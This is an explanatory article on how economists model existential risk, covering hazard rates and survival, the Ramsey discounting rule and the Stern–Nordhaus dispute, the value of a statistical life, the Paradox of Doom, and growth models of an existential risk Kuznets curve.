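# Economic Models of Growth, Discounting and Lock-In in the Study of Existential Risk

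## What existential risk is and the economic ideas used to study it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers did much of the early work. Economists came later, with tools built for other purposes: models of economic growth, rules for weighing future benefits against present costs, ways of putting a money value on small risks of death, and theories of how societies get stuck with a technology or an institution.

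### Extinction and other permanent losses

The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow (Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level whose descendants never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. In each case humanity survives but loses most of what it could have had. Greaves also excludes some kinds of extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction counts only if it is premature. Slow evolution into a successor species with equally rich minds would not count.

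Existential catastrophes differ from the shocks economists usually study because they are permanent. A recession that cuts output by 5 percent for three years costs 15 percent of one year's output, and then the economy recovers. Extinction eliminates the output of every later year. Over the first century alone, that loss is a hundred years' output, more than 600 times the cost of the recession. Wars can be far worse than recessions, but West Germany and Japan rebuilt within a generation of 1945. Governments also learn from recessions and wars and change their policies for the next one, which would be impossible after an extinction.

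Philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. If the value of the future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction destroys an enormous amount of it. On "person-affecting" views, what matters is whether an outcome is worse for someone in particular, and it is much less clear that people who never exist have lost anything. Greaves adds that giving enough weight to suffering, or to the harm humans do to animals, could even reverse the judgement that extinction is bad. Many people with such views would still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe of the same order. Some economists avoid the dispute by counting only people now alive.

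### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

To describe the danger over time, economists use a hazard rate, δ: the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate added up over the years is the cumulative risk, and the chance of survival is e (about 2.718) raised to minus that sum. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of surviving t years is

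S(t) = e^(−δt)

Cumulative risk is the sum of the yearly rates of risk, so unlike the chance of catastrophe, it can exceed 1. At a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year, cumulative risk over a century is 0.1, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival falls to about 37 percent.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate of the danger, a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate of about 0.18 percent a year. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes account for almost none of it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have lasted, that natural risk is below one in 870,000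 a year. Ord's rate is about 1,600 times that limit. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a higher rate for advanced AI, purely as an illustration. At 1 percent a year for 40 years, the chance of survival is 67 percent.

| Constant hazard rate | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 a year (upper limit for natural risk) | 99.99% | 99.9% |
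| 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% |
| 0.18% a year (Ord's one in six per century) | 83% | 16% |
| 1% a year (Jones's illustration) | 37% | less than 0.01% |

The table's last column shows why Ord thinks the present danger cannot go on for long. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave the period a handful of centuries at most, because people will either bring the risk down or eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe for good only if cumulative risk, the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, is finite. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.18 percent and falls by 1 percent of itself each year. Cumulative risk then never exceeds about 0.18, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is 83 percent. A slower decline may not be enough.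 If the hazard rate falls only in proportion to one over the number of years elapsed, cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

AI contributes most of Ord's one in six estimate of existential risk. His breakdown, repeated in his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, gives 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for pandemics (nearly all of it from engineered ones), and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. The 1 in 10 is the product of two judgements, which Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues: a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Neither comes from a record of past cases. In the 2024 talk, Ord said that the published figures were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed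 much. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* complains that his book never says precisely what "unaligned AI" covers.

Newer forecasts still disagree. The journalist Tim Harford collects several in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, or more than 1 percent a year. A panel of AI forecasters considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills about a tenth of the world's population by 2050, and put the chance below 5 percent, or roughly 0.2 percent a year at most. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

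Some critics go further and would keep such numbers out of policy altogether. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, written in 2024 and reposted in 2026, argues that no validated model or method supports them, so guesses are treated as measurements. This is a good reason not to base a policy on any single figure, but a weaker objection to economic models that use a range of hazard rates to find the point at which the best decision changes.

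### Valuing a future that may not arrive

To compare policies, an economist needs to turn a whole future into one number. The standard one is expected discounted utility. Utility, u(c), is the welfare a person gets in a year from consumption c, meaning everything the person uses and enjoys that money can measure. For a population of constant size, the sum is

W = ∫ S(t) · e^(−ρt) · u(c(t)) dt

The integral adds up utility over all future time, with each year's utility reduced by two factors. The factor S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to that year. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts welfare merely because it comes later, at a rate ρ called pure time preference. At a ρ of 1 percent a year, welfare a century from now counts for 37 percent as much as the same welfare today. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption, c(t), for a while, whereas extinction sets every later term to zero, on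 the convention that being dead has a utility of zero.

Much then depends on the shape of u. Jones uses the form that is most common in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

γ is the curvature of utility, or how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half its earlier level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all.

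When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, so utility can grow forever. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, when γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is set to 1, the first doubling adds 1/2 to utility, the second adds 1/4 and the third adds 1/8, and the total gain never exceeds 1 however many doublings follow. Utility rises steeply at low levels of consumption and then flattens out just below ū. Past a certain point, more wealth adds very little to the value of a year of life, but an extra year of life still adds a great deal of utility.

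### The value of a statistical life

The gap between the ceiling and today's level of utility depends on ū, which economists cannot observe directly. They infer it from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. The value of a statistical life is the sum people will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use figures of this size to judge regulations. The current version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives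 a value of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year.

Jones turns the $10 million into a value for ū. A typical 40-year-old American has perhaps 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times yearly consumption per person. If γ is 2, ū is then 7 and today's utility is 6, so even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only one sixth better. If γ is 3, the gain would be at most one twelfth.

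*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) points out that the same $10 million, applied to a 1 percent risk of death, implies that each person would pay $100,000 to remove the risk, which is more than a year's output per head. The calculation is cautious in that it leaves out future generations, but it stretches the $10 million figure to a larger risk than those in typical regulations, which the EPA describes as changing people's yearly risk by no more than 1 in 1,000. Willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion to risk, since nobody can pay more than they own.

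### Growth, discounting and lock-in

Economic growth changes both the level of existential risk and society's ability to reduce it. The science that lets a laboratory design a vaccine can also help someone design a pathogen, but richer societies can give up more consumption for safety. Whether total risk rises or falls as technology advances depends on which effect is stronger at the time.

Discounting determines how much weight the future gets, and over long periods small differences in the discount rate matter more than almost anything else. At 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh rejects this implication in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). The Ramsey rule, the standard formula for the discount rate, has one part for pure time preference and another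 for the expectation that later generations will be richer.

Lock-in is a state, good or bad, that is very hard or impossible to leave once reached. It matters to existential risk because it can make a bad outcome permanent while everyone stays alive, as in Greaves's example of the global tyranny. Economists have studied milder forms of lock-in among competing technologies. In W. Brian Arthur's model, a few chance early choices can lead to one product taking the whole market. The chance that an arrangement lasts can be calculated in the same way as a chance of survival. If it has a 1 percent chance of ending in any year (its exit rate, k), it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost none of lasting a thousand years. A regime can be truly permanent only if its exit rate falls towards zero and stays there. Greaves notes that an observer living just after a takeover could not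 be sure that it was permanent, however likely that seemed.

### The kinds of evidence

No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so economists cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. They have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

Most of the literature is theory. A growth model can show the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, such as whether faster growth lowers cumulative risk, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold. Calibrated estimates put numbers into such models. They help identify which inputs matter most, but the results are only as sound as the inputs. Jones calls the hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent a year in *The A.I. Dilemma* "completely made up". The value of a statistical life, by contrast, is based on decades of studies of wages and of what people say they would pay for a lower risk of death.

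Surveys, market prices and government rules are evidence of how people and institutions discount the future in practice. Most of this evidence covers no more than a few decades, and how people save does not establish how much they ought to care about their descendants.

The evidence on lock-in is closer to ordinary observation. Historians and political scientists can measure how long states, constitutions and religions have lasted, although all of them had rivals or neighbours that a world regime would lack. Researchers can also measure how often people leave digital platforms and what they lose by leaving, and can begin to do the same with AI systems now in use. These cases are small, and courts, regulators and new competitors can still end the lock-in. Claims that advanced AI could remove such outside pressures concern systems that nobody has yet built. Researchers can use evidence about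 past institutions to test single steps in the arguments for those claims, such as the premise that regimes often fall when a ruler dies or an army changes sides, but not the conclusion.

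## How extinction risk enters the discount rate

The discount rate, r, is the rate at which the value of consumption falls with each year it is delayed. At 3 percent, a benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth about $22 today. The chance of extinction is one reason to discount the future, since nobody will receive the $100 if humanity has died out by then. Economists include that chance as one term in a formula named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey.

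### The Ramsey rule

The formula follows from the welfare sum W, in which the chance of survival S(t) and the factor e^(−ρt) both shrink the utility of year t. Measured against one extra unit of consumption today, one extra unit in year t is worth

R(t) = S(t) · e^(−ρt) · u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0))

Here u′ is marginal utility, the welfare that one more unit of consumption adds. For the utility function that Jones uses, u′(c) = c^(−γ). If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, marginal utility after t years is e^(−γgt) times what it was at the start. With a constant hazard rate, S(t) is e^(−δt). Multiplying the three factors gives

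R(t) = e^(−(ρ + δ + γg)t), and so r = ρ + δ + γg

The terms ρ and δ discount welfare itself, while γg discounts goods, because richer people get less welfare from each extra one. With growth of 2 percent a year and a γ of 2, people a century from now will be 7.4 times as rich as people today, and an extra dollar will bring them about 1/55 as much welfare.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He compared consuming a little more now with investing it for an instant and then consuming the proceeds. On the best path the two yield equal welfare, so marginal utility has to fall at the rate of interest r or, if society discounts later welfare at rate ρ, at r − ρ. Marginal utility falls at the rate γg, so r − ρ = γg. The equation has no term for extinction because Ramsey assumed a community that lasts forever. He thought the most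 serious danger he had left out was that wars and earthquakes could destroy savings.

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari showed that a person who may die before spending their savings discounts the future by the yearly chance of death, on top of any impatience. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal applied the same reasoning to the whole species in their 1979 book on exhaustible resources. A planner with no pure time preference would therefore still discount future welfare at the rate δ, the yearly chance of extinction.

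Discounting by the hazard rate δ works for extinction but not for every existential catastrophe. Under a permanent tyranny, or in a world of survivors at subsistence level, people still consume, and an extra unit of consumption may be worth more to them than to people today. If consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year and γ is 2, the growth term is −2 percent and the whole discount rate can be negative. In the rest of this section, δ is the hazard rate for extinction alone.

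The symbols vary by author. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, writes δ for pure time preference and η for curvature. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018) has a separate term, L, for "changing life chances". Other authors include the chance of extinction in pure time preference, which can make an economist who merely allows for extinction seem to care less about later generations.

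### Stern against Nordhaus

That confusion affects the best-known dispute about discounting. In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government called for deep, immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this conclusion depended on a near-zero discount rate for welfare. Stern had set that rate at 0.1 percent a year, entirely to allow for the risk of extinction.

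| Calibration | ρ + δ (%) | γ | g (%) | r (%) | Value today of $1 million in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0 + 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | $61,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2006, standard | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | $45 |
| Nordhaus, 2006, near-zero | 0.1 | 2.25 | 2 | 4.6 | $100 |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | $17 |

The 3 percent in the second row is the starting rate in Nordhaus's climate model, where it falls slowly to about 1 percent over 300 years. The $45 figure doesn't include this decline. Greaves lists Nordhaus's 2008 parameters as 1 percent for pure time preference and 5 percent overall. These differences matter little compared with the gap between $61,000 and $17.

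The dispute is only partly about pure time preference, though people often describe it that way. Stern's discount rate is 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's later rate is 5.5 percent. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 percentage points of that 4.1-point gap, and the growth term accounts for the other 2.7. In the 2006 version, pure time preference made up most of the gap. Nordhaus could lower one term and raise the other because he chose them together to match the return on capital in real economies.

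Nordhaus tested how this affected climate policy. His standard run gave an optimal carbon price of about $17 per ton of carbon in 2005. When he cut the pure rate of time preference to 0.1 percent and changed nothing else, the price rose to $159. When he also raised γ to 2.25, to match the market data again, the price fell to just under $20.

The choice between the two calibrations has little effect on a carbon tax but a large effect on the value of preventing extinction. The growth term discounts an extra dollar because future people will be richer. Extinction would eliminate the whole welfare of those people's lives, which only ρ and δ discount. In Nordhaus's standard run, even with its falling rate, welfare 200 years from now counts for roughly 1 percent as much as welfare today, compared with 82 percent in the near-zero run.

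### Choosing the rate of pure time preference

Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. But a few years earlier, he had told a private Cambridge society that the eventual death of the world had almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) credits the economist Ken-Ichi Akao with reconciling the two views by taking the talk to express Ramsey's personal discount rate and the later paper to concern the rate for a society.

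The main ethical argument for a ρ of zero is impartiality. A headache in 2150 is as bad as the same headache today. Greaves also reports an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and that living in the next would be slightly better for her and make no difference to anyone else. A positive ρ can still rank the later life lower.

Those who defend a positive ρ on ethical grounds answer that morality allows people to favour those close to them. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) make this case in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*. They call the view agent-relative ethics and think it probably matches how most people see future generations. Critics reply that this confuses what a person may do with what is valuable. A mother may buy her own son a present without believing that other children's happiness counts for less.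 A constant yearly rate is also a poor model of favouritism. Many people care more about their grandchildren than about strangers, but hardly anyone feels closer to the people of 2500 than to those of 2600. Yet a ρ of 1.5 percent gives the earlier group 4.5 times the weight.

Another worry is that a low ρ could demand too much sacrifice from people today. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300. Kenneth Arrow calculated that a zero rate could require people to save more than two thirds of their income, mostly for richer descendants. In Nordhaus's model, Stern's pure rate nearly doubles world saving and cuts present consumption by about 14 percent. These results depend on γ as well as ρ. A higher γ makes it less attractive to transfer money from a poorer generation to a richer one, without giving anyone's welfare less weight.

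On the market-based view, a democratic government should trade present consumption for future consumption on the same terms as savers do, and interest rates show what those terms are. Nordhaus supports this view with an example of what a near-zero rate can lead to. Suppose scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today, or 15 percent of a year's world consumption, to remove it, which Nordhaus finds absurd.

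The example is uncomfortable, but it does not establish a value for ρ. Neither do interest rates, which show at best the sum of the terms in the discount rate. Nordhaus fitted the same data with pure rates of both 3 percent and 0.1 percent. People not yet born take no part in the market, and private returns exclude costs and benefits to third parties. Greaves adds that the market return and the Ramsey rule apply to different questions. If the Ramsey rate is 1.4 percent and other investments earn 5 percent, a project that returns 3 percent is better than consuming the money but worse than investing it elsewhere.

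Market returns matter when discounting ordinary climate damage, because a government could invest at 5 percent and leave its descendants enough to more than cover their losses. It could not compensate anyone for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money. Market returns still measure what a safety programme costs in forgone investment, but they are a poor guide to how much the lives it might save should count.

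### Uncertain rates

An economist who cannot settle these arguments might simply average the candidate rates. In 1998 Martin Weitzman showed that this is a mistake over long periods. The quantity to average is the discount factor, e^(−rt), which says what a future dollar is worth today. With even odds that the right rate is 1 percent or 7 percent forever, the average factor at year 100 is

½ (e^(−1) + e^(−7)) ≈ 0.184

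Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. Weitzman's calculation averages the discount factors for the two rates, which gives an effective rate of about 1.7 percent at year 100 and about 1.35 percent at year 200. The effective rate keeps falling towards 1 percent because, after a century or two, the 7 percent case makes the future almost worthless, so nearly all the expected value comes from the 1 percent case. On this calculation, $1 million in 200 years is worth about $68,000 today, compared with $335 at the average rate of 4 percent.

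The result holds only if the uncertain rate persists. If the rate were drawn independently each year, with even odds of 1 or 7 percent, the effective rate would stay just under 4 percent forever. Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead of present values makes the effective rate rise over time rather than fall. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and to $1,097 at 7 percent. The average is about $550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 percent. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed that the declining rate is correct for persistent shocks, once the calculation allows for how much people value extra money in each case.

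Ramsey had his own reason for keeping the rate constant. He pointed out that if a society used a higher rate for the first fifty years, people in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people in 2000 would compare them at the higher one and might undo the plan. Weitzman's falling rate need not cause this inconsistency, because people in 2100 who abandon a plan after learning that 7 percent was the right rate are responding to new information.

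The same mathematics applies to an unknown hazard rate. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 0.01 percent or 1 percent, with even odds. At the average rate of about 0.5 percent, humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Averaging the chances of survival under the two rates instead gives about 45 percent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Setting δ to the average rate therefore greatly understates humanity's chance of surviving into the far future.

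### Hazards that policy cannot change

If ρ is zero, humanity lasts forever and life stays good, total welfare is infinite whatever anyone does, so the total cannot be used to rank policies. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans proved more generally that, under some mild-looking conditions, any complete ranking of endless streams of welfare must favour earlier welfare at least some of the time.

Extinction discounting uses the chance of extinction to weight the welfare of different generations impartially. The argument imagines an impartial judge who will be one of the people who ever live but does not know which. If there are infinitely many possible people, the judge cannot have an equal chance of being each of them, just as nobody can pick a whole number at random with equal odds for all. But the judge can assign equal chances conditional on each person's generation existing. The weight on a generation's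 welfare is then proportional to S(t), its chance of existing, so people in 3026 count for less in today's plans only because they may never be born.

Extinction discounting can treat generations equally only if each person's utility has an upper and a lower limit and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. The second condition requires that humanity is certain to end, and to end soon enough. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent and a steady number of births, the expected number of future births is 1,000 times the annual number. The total would be infinite if births grew by 0.2 percent a year indefinitely, or if the hazard rate fell fast enough to give a steady population some chance of lasting forever.

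The argument also assumes that the danger is outside human control, like an exploding star or the ageing of the sun. Such hazards justify almost no discounting. Stern's 0.1 percent is about 870 times the upper limit for natural risk, so nearly all of it must represent dangers that people create. Nordhaus thought extinction estimates gave only a vague justification for the figure.

### Hazards that policy can change

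A human-made danger belongs in the discount rate when the decision being made won't affect that danger. A government planning a sea wall can take the risk of nuclear war as given, and should allow for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit from the wall. It can't do the same when negotiating an arms treaty, because the treaty may change the risk.

Suppose every year of human survival yields the same utility, u. Then W = u / (ρ + δ), and a policy that lowers the hazard rate from δ to δ′ is worth

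u / (ρ + δ′) − u / (ρ + δ)

With a ρ of zero, cutting the hazard rate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent doubles the expected future from 500 years to 1,000. An analyst who put the original 0.2 percent into the discount rate and counted only changes in consumption would find no benefit. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, avoid this error by using a climate model in which policy alters the probability of extinction, so the choice is between present consumption and the existence of later generations.

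### The Paradox of Doom

If a higher δ raises the discount rate, people in a more dangerous world may be less willing to invest in safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models this effect. In each period, humanity faces a constant chance of extinction, and each person faces a separate, constant chance of dying. These two risks are the model's only sources of impatience.

A selfish person treats individual death and extinction alike, since either one ends that person's consumption. If the yearly chance is 1.25 percent for individual death and 0.1 percent for extinction, the person's discount rate is about 1.35 percent. For someone who cares equally about descendants, the rate is only 0.1 percent if births replace deaths, because the family goes on consuming after any one member dies but not after extinction. In the model's "selfish gene" version, births offset only part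 of the deaths because a child carries about half of a parent's genes.

If the chance of extinction rises to 1 percent, the selfish person's discount rate goes from 1.35 to 2.25 percent, while the rate of the person who cares about descendants rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger makes people less patient and so weakens the incentive to prevent it. This effect depends on uncertainty about when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the exact date, the discount rate before it would not change.

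The argument that impatience weakens prevention assumes that the hazard is fixed. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that an intervention will lower the risk, but every extinction-prevention project is meant to do that. The formula for W shows how much the exception covers. The table uses a ρ of 1 percent and measures each gain in years of present welfare.

| What the project does | Gain when δ is 0.1% | Gain when δ is 1% |
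|---|---|---|
| Adds one year's worth of welfare a century from now, with no effect on δ | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cuts δ by 0.1 percentage points forever | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Removes the hazard for one year | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Removes the hazard forever | 9.1 | 50 |

The paradox holds in the first two rows. Schools, dams and basic science lose value as the hazard rises, and so does a small permanent improvement in safety, because the remaining danger will probably destroy what it saves. The philosopher David Thorstad has used a related argument to question the value of cutting existential risk. The conclusion reverses in the last two rows. A project that removes the hazard forever is worth more than five times as much in the more dangerous world. Even if the project took 50 years to work, it would be worth more there, with a value today of about 18 years of welfare at the higher hazard and 5 at the lower.

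The value of reducing extinction risk also depends on the rate of pure time preference, ρ. If ρ is zero, removing the hazard for a single year adds about one year to humanity's expected future at any constant hazard rate δ, so a higher δ makes removing it neither more nor less attractive.

Growiec and Prettner also use their mechanism to explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. That explanation is harder to accept, since they also say that governments now behave as if the risk were close to zero, and people who believe the risk is zero cannot be discounting the future because of it. The mechanism could explain neglect only among people who take the danger seriously and doubt that anything can be done about it. The model provides no evidence on how many such people there are, or on whether they save and invest less than others.

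## Growth models: does technological progress raise or lower total risk?

In his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, David Thorstad works out what it is worth to cut existential risk for a single century if the danger afterwards is as high as before. Let q be the chance of catastrophe in any century, and count each century that humanity survives as one unit of welfare. The expected future is then

V = (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + … = (1 − q) / q

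Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks alone. The first factor in every term rises from 1 − q to 1 − q + fq, and the sum becomes

V′ = (1 − q + fq) / q = V + f

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f centuries of welfare in expectation. At Ord's one in six per century, the expected future is five centuries, and eliminating all risk for the next hundred years makes it six. A 10 percent cut adds ten years. The gain does not depend on q, the risk per century, because a higher q makes the cut more likely to prevent a catastrophe but also shortens the expected future afterward.

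The result is very different if risk later falls. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a thousand in every later one, abolishing this century's risk adds 167 centuries. Anyone who expects a long future, or who thinks that safety work today has enormous value, has to believe that the present is an unusually dangerous period that will end. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the term "time of perils" for such a period. For a long time, people who held this view mostly asserted that the period would end rather than explaining why. Growth economists have tried to explain why it might, and to work out whether faster progress would help.

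### Pollution, Russian roulette and the first models

The explanation began with a 1998 model of pollution by the economist Nancy Stokey, in which a society chooses how clean its production methods are. A poor society uses the dirtiest and most productive methods, so pollution grows with output. Above a certain income, people start giving up output for cleaner methods, and pollution falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality in the 1950s.

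*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) considers technologies that risk death instead of pollution. In its "Russian roulette" model, each round of research raises consumption by a fixed percentage but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether another round is worth the risk depends on the utility function. With a γ of 2 and a ū of 7, a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, and a final round that permanently raises consumption by 2 percent is worth taking only if its chance of disaster is below about 0.33 percent. Once people are ten times as rich, a year of life is worth 69 times yearly consumption, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 0.03 percent. As consumption grows, any fixed risk eventually becomes too high and research stops. If γ is below 1, the value of a year of life relative to consumption levels off, and society may continue research until a disaster kills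 everyone.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied these ideas to existential risk in a 2019 draft. In his model, consumption raises the hazard rate and safety goods lower it, and society divides its workers and researchers between consumption and safety goods. With moderate parameters, the hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern called the existential risk Kuznets curve. With other parameters, society cannot avert a catastrophe. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth during the time of perils raises risk at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run. He and Philip Trammell then rebuilt the argument around a simpler model.

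### Time spent at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk, the risk that accrues for each year spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since they can cause a catastrophe in any year in which they exist, whether or not anyone is inventing anything. Let A be the level of technology, Ȧ its increase per year, and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. Cumulative risk, X, is a sum over time, but if technology always advances it can also be written as a sum over levels of technology:

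X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

In the second form, each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose a dangerous range of technology has a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year and takes 50 years to cross. It adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. Crossing it twice as fast adds 0.05 and doesn't change the risk from higher levels, though people reach them 25 years earlier.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that such an acceleration lowers total risk if that risk was finite to begin with, and that otherwise a temporary acceleration makes no difference. People living through it might still think it was making the world more dangerous, because the hazard rate would climb faster than before. Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model, because it fixes the hazard rate at a positive level forever. They also imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924.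 The hazard rate might drop, but people would go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the shock were repeated enough times, one of those standoffs would end in disaster.

This result gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safer, and it applies only when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together.

### What a richer society will pay for safety

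To explain why risk might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and the planner chooses a fraction x of it, between 0 and 1. Consumption is C = A·x, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α is positive, so better technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. The exponent β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger, and it must be larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard rate when people consume everything they can. If they instead keep consumption where it was and devote the whole gain to safety, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half. If β were below α, the hazard rate would rise even with the whole gain devoted to safety, and only a collapse of consumption could prevent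 a catastrophe.

The planner maximises expected discounted utility. Raising x by 1 percent raises consumption by 1 percent, which is worth C^(1−γ) per unit of proportional increase. It also raises the hazard rate by β percent, which puts the rest of the future at greater risk. If v is the expected discounted value of that future, the best policy balances the two:

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

At first, technology is weak, the hazard rate is low and people are poor. The left side is larger than the right even when x is 1, so the planner makes no sacrifice and the hazard rate grows with technology at the rate αg. As people get richer and the future becomes worth more, the two sides become equal. From then on, the planner sacrifices more and more consumption, and the hazard rate is C^(1−γ) / (βv).

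Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ. If γ is 2, doubling consumption halves the left side, because another 1 percent of consumption adds half as much utility. The value of the future can't keep growing, since utility has a ceiling. The planner therefore tolerates about half the earlier hazard rate. With a lower γ, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner keeps taking risks for it.

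| Curvature of utility | Value of the future, v | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of avoiding catastrophe forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | Grows without limit, in proportion to C^(1−γ) | Settles at a positive constant | Zero |
| γ equal to 1 | Grows in proportion to time | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| γ above 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially | Positive |

The planner's discount rate does not affect which row applies. If γ is above 1, even an impatient planner eventually makes the world safe, although impatience delays this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that multiplying the level of technology by some factor has roughly the same effect on policy as dividing the discount rate by that factor, so greater wealth can partly substitute for patience in improving safety.

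The dividing line at γ = 1 is close to the values economists use. The Stern Review uses a γ of 1, which makes catastrophe certain in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Such estimates come from people's behaviour at ordinary incomes, but the result depends on how utility changes with income at levels far above any yet seen.

When γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten humanity's expected future. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values, the hazard rate settles at 0.5 percent a year, which gives an expected future of about 200 years. A society that stopped growing when its hazard rate was 0.1 percent a year could expect to last 1,000 years.

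### A simulated path

To illustrate the curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of their paper sets γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2, and both the discount rate and technology growth at 2 percent a year. The first year stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, so the present is year 75. They scale the hazard rate to about 0.1 percent today, to match Stern's figure. With these values, the hazard rate peaks around year 100 and then declines, and the chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe from today onward is about 65 percent.

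They then move technology ten years ahead at a stroke. This removes the years from 75 to 85, when the hazard rate would have risen from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and lowers cumulative risk by

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival rises by about 1.1 percent of itself, or 0.7 percentage points.

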